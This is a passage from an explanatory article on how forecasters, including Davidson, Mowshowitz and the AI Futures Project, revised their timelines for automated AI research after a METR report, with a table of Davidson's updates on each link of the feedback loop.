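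His other main objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field, because progress elsewhere may need data that researchers can't collect quickly. METR studied only AI research, so its report should not change their minds about this. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone on the same path as a superhuman AI researcher. Its developers don't fully agree about TED-AI either, giving it between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a more than threefold difference in odds.

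Tom Davidson thinks the report was strong evidence for earlier automation. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separates the issues in a similar way, dividing the feedback loop into links and considering how much the evidence strengthens the case for each one.

| Link in the loop | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|
| More capable AI does more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
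| More labour means more research, despite scarce compute | Slightly stronger |
| More research makes AI more capable | Slightly stronger |

A doubling of progress without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the most severe bottlenecks, which Davidson has seen economists argue for. A bottleneck could still appear later, which he had always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so progress could slow once companies stop scaling up. He therefore became much more inclined to expect early automation of AI research, but only moderately more inclined to expect research to keep accelerating on fixed compute afterwards.

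Davidson also notes that the less of the recent speed-up people attribute to AI, the more they should conclude that research has become more productive for some other reason. Anyone who accepts that progress got faster has to revise at least one link upwards, even if they doubt that AI provided much uplift.

Forecasters' different priors explain only part of their remaining disagreement. Mowshowitz suspects that many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and people who had discounted the companies' word believed METR. But if forecasters differed only in their priors, they would agree on what the report showed and multiply their odds by the same factor. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about that factor because they disagree about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

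The other explanation, that the measurements bear on the wrong parameters, fits more of the record. When the speed of a trend was in dispute, a few months of data were enough for Kokotajlo and Lifland to nearly agree and for Cotra to see that she had been too cautious. The disputes that remained were about how long a time horizon is enough, whether scarce compute will slow automated research later, and whether success in AI research carries over to other fields. Naam accepts that AI has become impressive, but he thinks forecasts based on METR's time horizons are badly wrong. He objects that benchmark tasks are too unlike the work inside AI companies, and more results from the same benchmarks would not resolve that objection.
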